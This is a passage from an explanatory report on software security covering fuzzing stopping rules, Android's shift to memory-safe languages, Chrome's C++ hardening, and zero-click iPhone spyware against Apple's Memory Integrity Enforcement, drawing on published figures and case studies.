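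Most new paths are harmless, so the next input should be less likely to expose a new vulnerability than to follow a new path. The tester can therefore use the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the chance of exposing a new vulnerability, as long as the test setup can recognise the vulnerability when an input triggers it.

Estimating how many behaviours remain is harder. One estimate is f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For libjpeg-turbo, this implies a total of about 6,370 paths from the 12-hour data and about 5,200 from the 24-hour data. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low. The first was probably too high, since the estimate at the end of the week was 5,408.

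AFL also violates these estimates' assumption that the chance of hitting a given flaw stays constant during a run. Like ClusterFuzz, it keeps adding to its pool of inputs, so that chance rises, and early inputs become a poor guide to what the next one will do. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops once the estimated risk falls below a target may need to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk does.

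They proposed two corrections. One counts only behaviours seen once since the fuzzer last added to its pool. The other makes a separate estimate for each input in the pool and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) later tested both on adaptive fuzzing of eight programs. Estimates from the first were still too low, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Those from the second were too high, typically by a factor of about 70, which is the more cautious error.

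The original estimate can also be too high, because one input may reach many new blocks of code at once. Lee and Böhme fuzzed Freetype2, a font library, for 24 hours without letting the fuzzer adapt. It executed 425 blocks exactly once, but only 59 inputs accounted for them. When they then ran as many inputs again as in the first 24 hours, 58 reached new code. The estimate based on the 59 inputs was therefore almost exactly right, while the one based on the 425 blocks was about seven times too high. For adaptive fuzzing, counting inputs instead of blocks reduced the typical overestimate from a factor of about 70 to about 33.

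Even a perfect estimate of this kind measures only the chance that the same fuzzer's next input will find a flaw, not how many flaws remain. If a hundred flaws remain and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being found by the next input, the chance that the input finds any of them is only one in ten million.

### When to stop

*Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), a blog post by a Microsoft data scientist, explains why forecasts from fuzzing data can go badly wrong. It starts from the same sum over flaws and assumes that neither the product nor the fuzzer changes during the run. The author found that a few groups of bugs, each with its own probability, were enough to fit the available data almost perfectly.

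But a good fit to past finds is weak evidence about the distant future. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that each input has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding, and another 100 with a one-in-a-billion chance. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found all of the first group, but there is only about a 10% chance that it has found any of the second. The curve looks flat at 100, and any forecast based on it would miss half the bugs. According to the Microsoft post, only short- or medium-term forecasts are possible, however long the fuzzer has already run. A similar gap between easy and hard bugs could also explain why growth picked up again on libxml2.

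Some fuzzing curves don't visibly flatten even after millions of inputs. The Microsoft post cites a 2008 analysis of more than 250 Windows Vista parsers, the components that read files and other structured data. Most of the parsers that crashed did so within 500,000 inputs, but one fuzzer's curve still hadn't flattened after 27 million.

Since the curve can't tell a maker that the bugs have run out, the post offers a stopping rule based on cost:

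1. Estimate what it costs to deal with a vulnerability that outsiders know about.
2. Multiply this by the chance that outsiders will find or exploit a bug the maker leaves in place.
3. Subtract the cost of handling and fixing a bug internally. The result is the most the maker should spend on finding the next bug.
4. Fuzz until the spending reaches that limit. If a potentially exploitable bug turns up first, reset the spending to zero and continue.

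Suppose a publicly known vulnerability costs the maker $200,000, the chance that outsiders find a given bug is 50%, and an internal fix costs $5,000. The limit is then $95,000. At $10 per machine-day, the 24th bug in the earlier example costs about $82,000 to find and the 25th about $164,000, so the maker should expect to stop at 24. Setting the chance at 100%, as the post advocates, raises the limit to $195,000, which is enough to pay for only one more bug.

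The rule doesn't work for a maker that wants to keep out every attacker. The post points out that attackers will search for longer if a vulnerability is worth more to them than it costs the maker, and that state-sponsored groups may not care about profit. In the example, the maker has spent about $164,000 on computing by the time it finds its 24th bug. An attacker with the same fuzzer could expect to find one new bug for the same amount, a small sum for an intelligence agency. According to the post, the main benefit of fuzzing is therefore that it raises the cost of entry for new attackers.

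The rule also leaves out customers' losses unless they cost the maker something. A maker that counted those losses would fuzz for longer, but the number of bugs found grows so slowly that even a tenfold higher limit would add only three or four.

A simpler policy is to stop when progress becomes slow. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. This rule is easy to apply before the fuzzer has found any bugs, but it ignores what a missed vulnerability would cost. Either rule would help a maker move machines from a program where fuzzing has stalled to one where it is still making progress. In 2018 Böhme criticised OSS-Fuzz for giving each project roughly the same computing time, although fuzzing stalls within hours on some programs and keeps making progress for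 days on others.

### A different searcher has a different curve

The probability pᵢ depends on the fuzzer as well as the flaw. Böhme's talk gives the example of a program that crashes only if its four-character input is "bad!". A fuzzer that picks all four characters at random needs about 4 billion attempts on average. One that starts from "bad?" and changes one character at a time needs about 1,000. A coverage-guided fuzzer that starts from a random input needs about 10,000, because it keeps each input that gets one more character right. The random fuzzer would need around 400,000 machines to find the crash as quickly as the coverage-guided fuzzer does on one, if both try inputs at the same speed.

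The reassuring result about outsiders with a thousand times as many machines therefore holds only if they use the maker's method. If their method easily triggers flaws that the maker's fuzzer almost never hits or can't reach, the maker's earlier work leaves most of these flaws in place, and the outsiders find them quickly at first. This applies to a researcher who builds a new generator of test files, and to the AI models that began searching heavily fuzzed software in 2026.

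The Microsoft post describes this from experience. A team runs a sophisticated fuzzer for many millions of inputs until it seems to have found everything, and the next day somebody finds many new bugs with five lines of Python. The post infers that the spread of probabilities depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. It reports no test of this, but the arithmetic supports it if the fuzzers differ enough. Suppose the maker in the earlier example adds a second fuzzer that also finds 10 bugs on its first day, half of which the first fuzzer has already found. The maker gets five new bugs from one extra machine-day, whereas getting five more from the first fuzzer would mean adding 31 machines.

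## Android's move to memory-safe languages

Besides fuzzing, which finds flaws in code already written, Google has tried to keep developers from adding flaws to Android, its phone operating system. Since about 2019, Android's developers have written more and more new code in languages that rule out memory-safety vulnerabilities, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. According to the Android Open Source Project, these had been the most common kind of Android vulnerability since the first release. Their number fell from 223 in 2019 to about 36 in 2024, although Google left most of the old code in place. The change of language probably explains much, but not all, of the fall.

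### How a language rules out a flaw

In C and C++, developers manage memory themselves, and two mistakes are common. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of a block of memory. A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a block and then keeps using it, even though the block may now hold something else. An attacker who controls the misplaced data can often take over the program.

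Java and Kotlin prevent out-of-bounds accesses by checking every access to a list against the list's length. They prevent use-after-free errors by freeing memory automatically, and only once nothing in the program refers to it. Programs run slower and use more memory as a result, so developers rarely use these languages for the lowest levels of an operating system.

Rust gives developers the low-level control of C++ but moves much of the checking to the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of use. Other code may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if the borrowing could outlast the data, which prevents a use-after-free. If the compiler can't check lengths in advance, Rust checks them while the program runs, so an attempted overflow stops the program instead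 of overwriting memory.

The Rust compiler cannot verify some operations, such as controlling hardware or calling C code. Developers put these in blocks marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for correctness themselves. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. Most of Rust's checks still apply there, and reviewers know which code needs extra attention. For example, Android's software for ultra-wideband radio has two uses of unsafe, and the extra attention they received led developers to discover a possible timing error and guard against it (Google, 2022).

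Requiring a memory-safe language prevents a whole class of flaws, including ones the maker's own testers would almost never have found, whereas fuzzing and auditing remove flaws one at a time. The effect of the requirement therefore doesn't depend on whether outsiders search for flaws the same way the maker does.

### Android's vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2025

Google publishes the share of Android vulnerabilities that involve memory safety and, for some years, how many there were. Dividing that number by the share gives a rough total for vulnerabilities of all types.

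| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Implied total | Implied other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 236 | 151 |
| 2024 | 36 (estimate) | 24% | 150 | 114 |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% | – | – |

Google extrapolated the 2024 figure from the 27 flaws counted up to September. The Hacker News (2025) later put the number at fewer than 50. The count fell overall but rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports.

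Memory-safety flaws' share of the total exaggerates the improvement up to 2022 because the number of other flaws more than doubled. If that number had stayed at 70, memory-safety flaws would have made up 55% of the 2022 total instead of 36%. The change for users was also smaller, since the total fell by about a fifth. Google described the total as fairly steady, at around 20 a month.

The rise in other flaws makes it less likely that memory-safety flaws declined because people lost interest in Android, since both kinds should then have become rarer. Part of the decline may still have come from searchers turning to other flaws as memory errors became harder to find. Between 2022 and 2024 the other flaws fell by about a quarter, so less searching or stricter counting may explain some of the later decline. But memory-safety flaws fell by 58% over the same two years.

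The flaws that remain are also less dangerous on average. In 2022 memory-safety flaws were 36% of the total but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Over several years they made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used. Most of the flaws in Android's Java code are logic errors, such as a missing permission check. Google points out that such an error usually exposes one resource, and only to an attacker whose code is already running on the phone. A memory error can give the attacker everything the faulty program can access, which makes it more useful in an exploit chain.

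### Why the count fell without a rewrite

Google used memory-safe languages mainly for new code and left existing C++ largely alone. This can work because many discovered flaws are in recent code, and some of the flaws in older code have already been found and fixed.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long flaws survive. The researchers linked 5,914 CVE entries from 11 open-source projects to the code changes that fixed them, then used the age of the surrounding lines to estimate when developers had introduced each flaw. The estimate for any one flaw can be wrong by years, but on 1,171 flaws whose origin was known, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

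| Project | Average lifetime (days) |
|---|---|
| Chromium, the basis of Chrome | 758 |
| Firefox | 1,339 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 |
| Tcpdump, a network analyser | 3,169 |
| All flaws | 1,501 |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution with a half-life of 1,041 days, or 2.85 years. In the three projects with the most data, memory errors lasted about as long as other types, so the overall half-life is a reasonable guide for memory-safety flaws. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of all flaws stay unfixed for more than a year. It also found that a flaw takes at least four code changes on average to form, which helps explain why its starting date is hard to determine.

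Google calculates from these lifetimes that five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The shorter lifetimes in Android and Chromium give a factor of 7.4.

Suppose the half-life is three years, and developers add 100 flaws a year and people find 100. The product then contains about 433 latent flaws. The table compares four policies and counts flaws found by anyone, inside or outside the company.

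| Policy | Finds per year at the start | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years | Latent flaws after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 433 |
| Search twice as hard | 200 | 125 | 106 | 102 | 220 |
| Add half as many flaws | 100 | 75 | 63 | 56 | 243 |
| Add no more flaws | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 54 |

Searching twice as hard halves the number of latent flaws, but people still end up finding about 100 a year because developers keep adding that many. The yearly count falls permanently only if developers add fewer flaws. In the last row, it falls by seven-eighths in nine years, even though nobody has rewritten any old code.

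Google ran a more realistic simulation, which assumed that the code base doubles every six years, flaws last 2.5 years on average, and developers take ten years to switch new work to memory-safe languages. By the simulation's final year, memory-safety vulnerabilities had dropped substantially, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

Android's memory-safety flaws declined faster than this account can easily explain. Even if developers had added none after 2019, a half-life of 2.85 years would have cut the count from 223 to about 66 by 2024, and Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years would have cut it to about 30. The estimate for 2024 was 36, although developers were still adding memory-unsafe code. Google did not support Rust until Android 12, released in 2021, and in Android 13 a year later, 79% of new native code (low-level code written in C, C++ or Rust) was still C or C++.

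Old flaws may also disappear more slowly than the measured lifetimes suggest. The measurements cover only flaws that people have fixed, and in a growing code base many of those are young because much of the code is new. If the code doubles every six years and new flaws increase at the same rate, a measured average lifetime of 4.1 years corresponds to a true average of about 7.8. OpenBSD's oldest flaws also became rarer more slowly than they would under exponential decay.

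Something besides the change of language therefore probably contributed. Google credits the fuzzing and hardened memory allocator (the component that assigns blocks of memory to programs) that it added for the old C and C++ code over the same period. But it argues that such tools can't explain most of the shift, because other projects adopted them and their mix of flaws didn't change in the same way.

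The lifetime study partly supports that argument. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzing, which spread from about 2016, to shorten the lives of memory errors in the Linux kernel, but they saw no difference in trend between memory errors and other flaws. Fuzzers may still have caught many errors before release, which the study would mostly miss because such errors seldom get CVE entries. Across all the projects, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days annually, while the distribution of lifetimes kept its shape. The researchers think it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as others fixed them than that new flaws were becoming rare.

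### One near miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw, CVE-2025-48530, in about five million lines.

The flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading AVIF images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's allocator, Scudo, places inaccessible regions called guard pages around large blocks of memory. The overflow would have hit a guard page and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have exploited it on phones that use Scudo. Google gave the flaw a CVE number anyway to make sure the fix got priority.

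One flaw is very little data. If flaws occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. But even at the upper end, Rust's rate would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, so the small sample matters less than whether the two rates are comparable.

There are several reasons to doubt that they are:

- The Rust code is younger. With an average lifetime of four years, people would have found only about 40% of the flaws in two-year-old code. Allowing for this raises the Rust estimate from 0.2 to about 0.5.
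- Searchers may know Rust less well or expect to find nothing in it. Vander Stoep gives no measure of search effort for either language.
- The C and C++ figure may come from unusually bad code. In 2022 Google reported a density of more than one per thousand lines for "many" components, and named media, Bluetooth and short-range radio as examples. Measured against the 46 per million lines that Shi and colleagues found in Firefox, Rust's advantage would be about 230-fold.

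All three corrections reduce the ratio, and together they could bring it down to about 100. Less searching of the Rust code could not plausibly explain a gap that large. A better baseline would be C++ that the same developers wrote in the same years, but Vander Stoep uses historical data.

Unsafe blocks make up 4% of Android's five million lines of Rust, or about 200,000 lines. At Google's vulnerability density for C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but people have found one. At Firefox's density, they would contain about nine, so the evidence that unsafe Rust is safer than ordinary C++ is decent but weaker than the headline ratio suggests.

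### What prevention costs

Bug hunting takes ongoing work. Google says that teams need constant pressure to fuzz their code and to sort and fix what the fuzzers find, and that coverage stays low as a result. Mitigations slow the product down or use more memory every time it runs. Most of the extra work of using Rust comes at the beginning, when developers learn the language and connect it to existing C++ code.

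Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size, written by Android developers at Google, many of whom use both languages:

- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions.
- They spent about 25% less time in code review.
- For medium and large changes, the rollback rate (how often Google had to withdraw a change after accepting it) was about four times lower.

If these differences come from the language, prevention recovers some of the effort it takes, because developers spend less time correcting and withdrawing their work. But the type of work may also explain the differences, since developers tend to use Rust for new components and C++ for changes to old ones, which are more likely to break something elsewhere. The review gap also widened between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to growing expertise, so a company new to Rust shouldn't expect to save as much time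 in its first year.

The figures also leave out the cost of training and tools. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to make Rust and C++ easier to combine. Chrome's security team is less positive about the transition than Android's. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the "velocity friction" of working in a new language and says developers can't be expected to absorb all of it. The company is therefore building a central kit that lets Rust code use Chromium's existing functions.

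Writing a component in a memory-safe language can also reduce its memory use. Android isolates risky C++ components in separate processes, but because its ultra-wideband software is in Rust, Google could run it inside an existing process and save several megabytes.

### The code that stays exposed

Much of an Android phone's software lies outside Google's direct control. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists 50 entries from makers of chips and other components. One was a memory-corruption flaw in code for Qualcomm chips that attackers may already have been exploiting. It affected more than 200 chip models, according to Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*. Google's long-run vulnerability data cover its own and open-source code in the Android platform, so a fall in those figures can overstate how much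 safer whole phones have become.

A phone's modem handles its mobile connection and runs what is essentially its own operating system, which Android's defences don't cover. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes tens of megabytes of C and C++ code in the modems of Google's Pixel phones. Google's own researchers have taken control of Pixel modems over the internet. In April 2026 Google announced a Rust replacement for the Pixel 10 modem code that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address directory.

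Old Android code can also contain very serious flaws. In November 2026 Google fixed a buffer overflow in the code that makes preview images, which could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* reports that the file carries a 2017 copyright notice, though the flaw may be newer. It also reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes. Flaws in those versions remain as the code ages, so new discoveries help attackers without making the owners any safer.

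The monthly totals for 2026 don't show whether the long decline continued. Google patched 25 vulnerabilities in October (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November. These totals don't separate memory-safety flaws from other flaws, and like all such counts, they depend on how hard people searched.

Google also decides what counts as an Android vulnerability and how severe it is. Li-Yates (2026), an independent researcher who sent Google 95 reports in a year, says in *justafewbugs* that the company closed eight of them as duplicates or as not being vulnerabilities, and later fixed the reported flaws in released software. This is one person's account of a dispute over payment, and a true duplicate would still be counted under somebody else's report. The account doesn't show that Google's trend is wrong, since a practice that stayed the same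 would affect every year. A change in practice that affected memory errors more than other flaws would distort the trend, and outsiders couldn't easily detect such a change.

### Chrome's remaining C++

The vast majority of Chromium's code is still C++, so Google has put much of its effort into making C++ errors harmless. One of its main tools is MiraclePtr, which replaces ordinary pointers (references to a place in memory). If the program frees a block of memory while a MiraclePtr still refers to it, the block stays out of use until that reference is gone. The bug remains, but an attacker can't fill the block with their own data. Google credits MiraclePtr with a major reduction in use-after-free bugs. A related tool, MiracleObject, is meant to neutralise up to 90% of those on the main thread of Chrome's graphics process, with some loss of speed.

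To prevent buffer overflows, Google has been replacing pointers with "spans", which store a pointer and its length together so that the program can check each access. By July 2026, 97% of Chrome's own code compiled without warnings under strict rules against unsafe buffers. Google is now extending this work to the graphics libraries that Chrome depends on.

In the same post, Google predicts that run-time mitigations "will hit diminishing marginal returns within the next few years". Checks made while a program runs use more computing resources than guarantees made when it is compiled. Even heavily protected C++ has to run in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what an attacker can reach, and this slows the browser down. Google gives no measurements to support the prediction and has an interest in persuading its developers to switch, but the reasoning fits Android's experience with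 ultra-wideband.

Google uses Rust for new components in Chrome, as it does in Android, but in Chrome it is also replacing old code that has a history of many bugs, such as the code that reads images and fonts. Vander Stoep reports that Rust versions have already replaced the old code for PNG images, web fonts and the JSON data format. Old code has fewer flaws on average, but this code handles files from any website, and its record of frequent bugs is a good reason to expect more.

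## Zero-click attacks on a hardened iPhone

Apple has been adding mitigations to the iPhone since its early years, and spyware companies still break into it. Some use zero-click attacks, which require no action by the victim, such as tapping a link. Investigators exposed such attacks in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The hardening has made attacks more difficult to build, because attackers must now chain multiple flaws together, and fixes regularly break these chains. But once a chain exists, others can reuse it with little effort against phones that lack the latest updates. In 2025 and 2026, exploit kits made for spying reached ordinary thieves in this way.

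### Defences before 2025

The iPhone's oldest defences limit which programs run and what they can reach. Code signing means the phone runs only programs with a valid cryptographic signature from Apple or an Apple-approved developer, so attackers can't just load their own. Sandboxing confines each program to its own files and a few system services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) shows how much work this creates for attackers. After taking over the Safari process that displays web pages, users of the DarkSword exploit kit had to break into the graphics process, then a more privileged system service, and finally the kernel, the core of the operating system.

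Apple added pointer authentication in 2018. An attacker who can corrupt memory often overwrites a pointer that determines which code runs next. With pointer authentication, the chip attaches a short cryptographic signature to such a pointer and checks it before using the pointer. If the signature is wrong, the program crashes instead of running code the attacker chose.

Apple introduced BlastDoor with iOS 14, a few months before Google researchers first described it in January 2021. Anyone who knows a person's phone number can send an iMessage, and the phone has to process it before the owner sees it. BlastDoor does most of this processing in a tightly sandboxed program written largely in Swift, Apple's memory-safe language. An attacker who finds a flaw there still can't reach much of the phone.

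Lockdown Mode (2022) is an option for people who expect to be targets. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off link previews and disables some complex web features, which leaves less code for an attacker to reach. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), an exploit kit called Coruna stops without infecting the phone when it detects Lockdown Mode. Its developers may have been unable to attack such phones or wanted to avoid owners likely to have their phones examined. But people have to turn the mode on before an attack and accept a less convenient phone.

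### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It is meant to make most memory-safety vulnerabilities useless to attackers, including those nobody has found. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how it works:

1. The memory allocator groups blocks by the type of data they hold. Attackers who exploit a use-after-free usually need the program to refill a freed block with a different type of data, and the grouping makes this difficult.
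2. The allocator can separate only whole pages of 16 kilobytes, so it can't protect small blocks of the same type from each other. The system therefore gives each small block a secret tag, and a valid pointer to the block carries the same tag.
3. The chip compares the two tags at every access and blocks the access if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, which stops a program from writing past the end of one block into the next. A block also gets a new tag when the program reuses it, so old pointers no longer work.
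4. The chip checks immediately. Arm, which designed the underlying tagging technology, also offers a mode that reports errors after a delay, but this would give an attacker time to act.
5. Further protections keep the tags secret. For example, processors save time by guessing which instructions come next, and the timing of these guesses can reveal hidden data. Apple designed its chip so that tags don't affect the guesses.

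The secrecy matters because Arm's tags are only four bits long. With 16 possible values, a blind guess is right about once in 16 attempts, and an attack that needs two correct guesses works about once in 256. Each wrong guess can crash the program and leave a record, which is a serious problem for a spy trying to stay unnoticed.

Before Apple introduced memory tagging, GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for Google's Pixel phones, already had its own version, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025). Google also offered tagging to Android users who joined its programme for people at risk. Apple turned it on by default for the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Other companies' apps get the full protection only if their developers choose it, and older iPhones lack the necessary chip.

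Attackers can still use some flaws despite Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). If a program writes past the end of one field into another field of the same memory block, the tags match and the chip doesn't detect the error. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare. MIE also doesn't address logic errors.

### Apple's own tests

Apple's offensive research team, whose job is to attack the company's products, worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025. It started with theoretical attacks, then moved to simulations and finally to prototype hardware.

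To evaluate MIE, the team first tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple devices so that they would work on a protected system. Attackers had built those chains before MIE existed, so the team also picked recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive it and worked through every way of exploiting them. Apple reports that the team could not rebuild any of the chains, even by substituting new bugs, and shows where MIE stops six of them. The team concluded that MIE will make chains "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain".

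The most important result is that the substitutions failed. Memory-safety bugs are normally interchangeable, so when one is fixed, an attacker can use another. In Anderson's million-bug example, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a bug, and fixing bugs barely changes that. A mitigation that made 99% of the bugs useless would raise the time needed to find a usable one to about 100,000 hours. The 99% is illustrative, since Apple hasn't published the share of bugs that MIE stops.

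The evidence is limited because Apple tested its own product and doesn't say how many hours its team spent on each chain. The second test also covered only vulnerabilities that Apple already knew about.

### A kernel exploit in six days

In May 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced the first public exploit that corrupts memory in the macOS kernel on a Mac protected by MIE. Calif used two vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, running macOS 26.4.1. Its staff found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit on 1 May. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, helped find the bugs and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past MIE took human expertise.

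This shows that one important part of an attack can take a small expert team less than a week, although the six days don't include Calif's earlier research into how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging. The result doesn't refute Apple's claim, which was about cost, and Calif agrees that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof".

A zero-click attack on an iPhone would also take more steps than Calif's exploit, which assumed the attacker could already run programs on the Mac. A remote attacker would first have to get in through a message and escape from a sandbox. Apple offers up to $500,000 for an attack that goes from a malicious iPhone app to the kernel, and up to $2 million for one that starts with only a phone number or email address. Calif is withholding its 55-page technical report until Apple fixes the flaws, so outsiders can't yet judge how widely the method applies.

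AI could still undermine MIE without defeating its design. If a model made searching 100 times faster, the 100,000 hours in the example above would fall back to 1,000. Calif expects that some of the many bugs AI systems are now finding will be powerful enough to work despite even advanced mitigations.

### Campaigns from 2021 to 2026

The table lists the main attacks in the order they became public. It shows only defences added later, because code signing, sandboxing and, on models from 2018 onwards, pointer authentication were in place throughout.

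| Made public | Attack | Route to the victim | iOS versions affected | Later defences available | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | FORCEDENTRY (Pegasus spyware) | iMessage, zero-click | Before 14.8 | BlastDoor | Activists |
| June 2023 | Operation Triangulation | iMessage, zero-click | Two of its flaws fixed in 16.5.1 and 16.6 | BlastDoor from iOS 14, Lockdown Mode from iOS 16 | Staff of the security company Kaspersky, among others |
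| September 2023 | BLASTPASS (Pegasus) | iMessage, zero-click | Before 16.6.1 | BlastDoor; Lockdown Mode, which blocked it | An employee of a civil-society group in Washington |
| August 2025 | WhatsApp flaw CVE-2025-55177, used with an iOS flaw | WhatsApp, zero-click | Before 18.6.2 | Lockdown Mode | Fewer than 200 people warned |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-20700, part of DarkSword | Visit to a website | DarkSword seen on 18.4 to 18.7 | Lockdown Mode | People in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine |
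| 2 September 2026 | Pegasus in Serbia | iMessage, zero-click | Probably before 18.4.1 | BlastDoor, Lockdown Mode | One confirmed infection |
| Late September 2026 | CVE-2026-86950 | Malicious file, delivery unknown | Before 27; fixed in 26.7.1 | All of these, with MIE on the newest models | Not disclosed |
| From 29 October 2026 | Apple warnings in 99 countries | Reportedly zero-click | Not disclosed | All of these, with MIE on the newest models | German politicians, among others |

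BlastDoor did not stop Pegasus, the spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. FORCEDENTRY, an exploit used to install Pegasus, was in use within months of BlastDoor's release. Euronews' *Update your iPhone to the newest iOS to avoid Pegasus security bug* (2021) reported the fix that September. The flaw was in CoreGraphics, which draws images and PDF files. Five years later, CVE-2026-86950 was also a flaw in CoreGraphics.

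The Serbian case is weaker evidence about the latest software, because the phone was probably at least seven months behind on updates. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) dates the infection to December 2025 and January 2026, and says Apple had probably fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, which came out in April 2025.

SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* counts 14 people in Serbia targeted with spyware of any kind. Twelve had received warnings from Apple, and investigators confirmed Pegasus on one of their phones. The other two had NoviSpy, which somebody has to install by hand. Cybernews' *Apple patches zero-day exploit possibly used in "extremely sophisticated" attacks* instead says that at least 14 people there were targets of Pegasus. It also suggests that CVE-2026-86950 may be connected to the Serbian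 attacks. CVE-2026-86950 stayed open until September 2026, so it can't be the flaw in Citizen Lab's case if Apple fixed that flaw by iOS 18.4.1.

The most recent wave is the hardest to assess. Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert* cites a Financial Times report that the attackers needed only their targets' phone numbers. But IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* notes that a warning doesn't prove an infection, and that nobody has publicly confirmed one among the German officials.

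These campaigns aren't yet a real-world test of MIE. The attacks up to August 2025 came before MIE, and the iPhone 17 has never run the iOS 18 versions on which Google saw DarkSword. Welingelichte Kringen's *Herstelzin op je iPhone?*, a Dutch news report, says DarkSword also works on iOS 26 before version 26.3, but doesn't say whether it works on the iPhone 17. For the last two rows, Apple hasn't said which models, if any, the attackers broke into.

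### What an attack costs

Prices are the most direct public evidence of whether attacks have become harder. In November 2025 Apple raised the maximum rewards in its bug bounty:

| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million |
| One-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Physical access to a locked phone | $250,000 | $500,000 |
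| Escape from an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses can raise the top reward to $5 million or more. Bypassing Lockdown Mode's protections adds 100% to the reward, or 150% if the flaw is also new in a test version of the software.

Brokers, who buy exploits and resell them to governments, offer more. Zerodium advertised up to $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain in 2019, and Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million in 2024.

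The increase fits the view that hardening works, but these prices have several weaknesses as evidence:

- They are maximums. Apple has paid more than 800 researchers over $35 million since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each. It told reporters that a $5 million award was possible in theory but not likely, according to SecurityWeek.
- Apple uses rewards to steer research. It quadrupled the maximum for one-click chains but only doubled the one for zero-click chains, which probably reflects its priorities more than any change in difficulty.
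- Brokers have an interest in advertising large sums, and what they actually pay is secret.
- Prices also depend on supply and demand. More government customers would push them up even if exploits were no harder to build. In 2020 Zerodium temporarily stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit because it was receiving too many.

Apple currently offers $10,000 for running code in the process that displays a web page, $300,000 for also escaping that process's sandbox, and $1 million for reaching the kernel. The first reward is 1% of the last, so if rewards even roughly track difficulty, nearly all the work of an attack is now in getting past the defences that remain after the first step.

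The contents of Coruna support this without relying on advertised prices. The kit contains 23 exploits in five complete chains. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's list, five exploits only bypass pointer authentication, five defeat a layer that protects the phone's memory even after an attacker controls the kernel, and two escape the browser's sandbox. So 12 of the 23 exist only because Apple added these mitigations.

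Attackers can also avoid a defence instead of defeating it. DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that this meant they didn't need to defeat the protections that stop unsigned programs from running.

### How long an exploit lasts, and who ends up using it

Coruna also gives a rough idea of how long an exploit works on an updated phone. It has five exploits for getting in through the browser, each for a different range of iOS versions. Going by Apple's release dates, the first range lasted about 27 months, from iOS 13 in September 2019 until the fix in December 2021. The next four lasted between five and seven months each, so fixes forced the developers to replace the browser exploit about twice a year.

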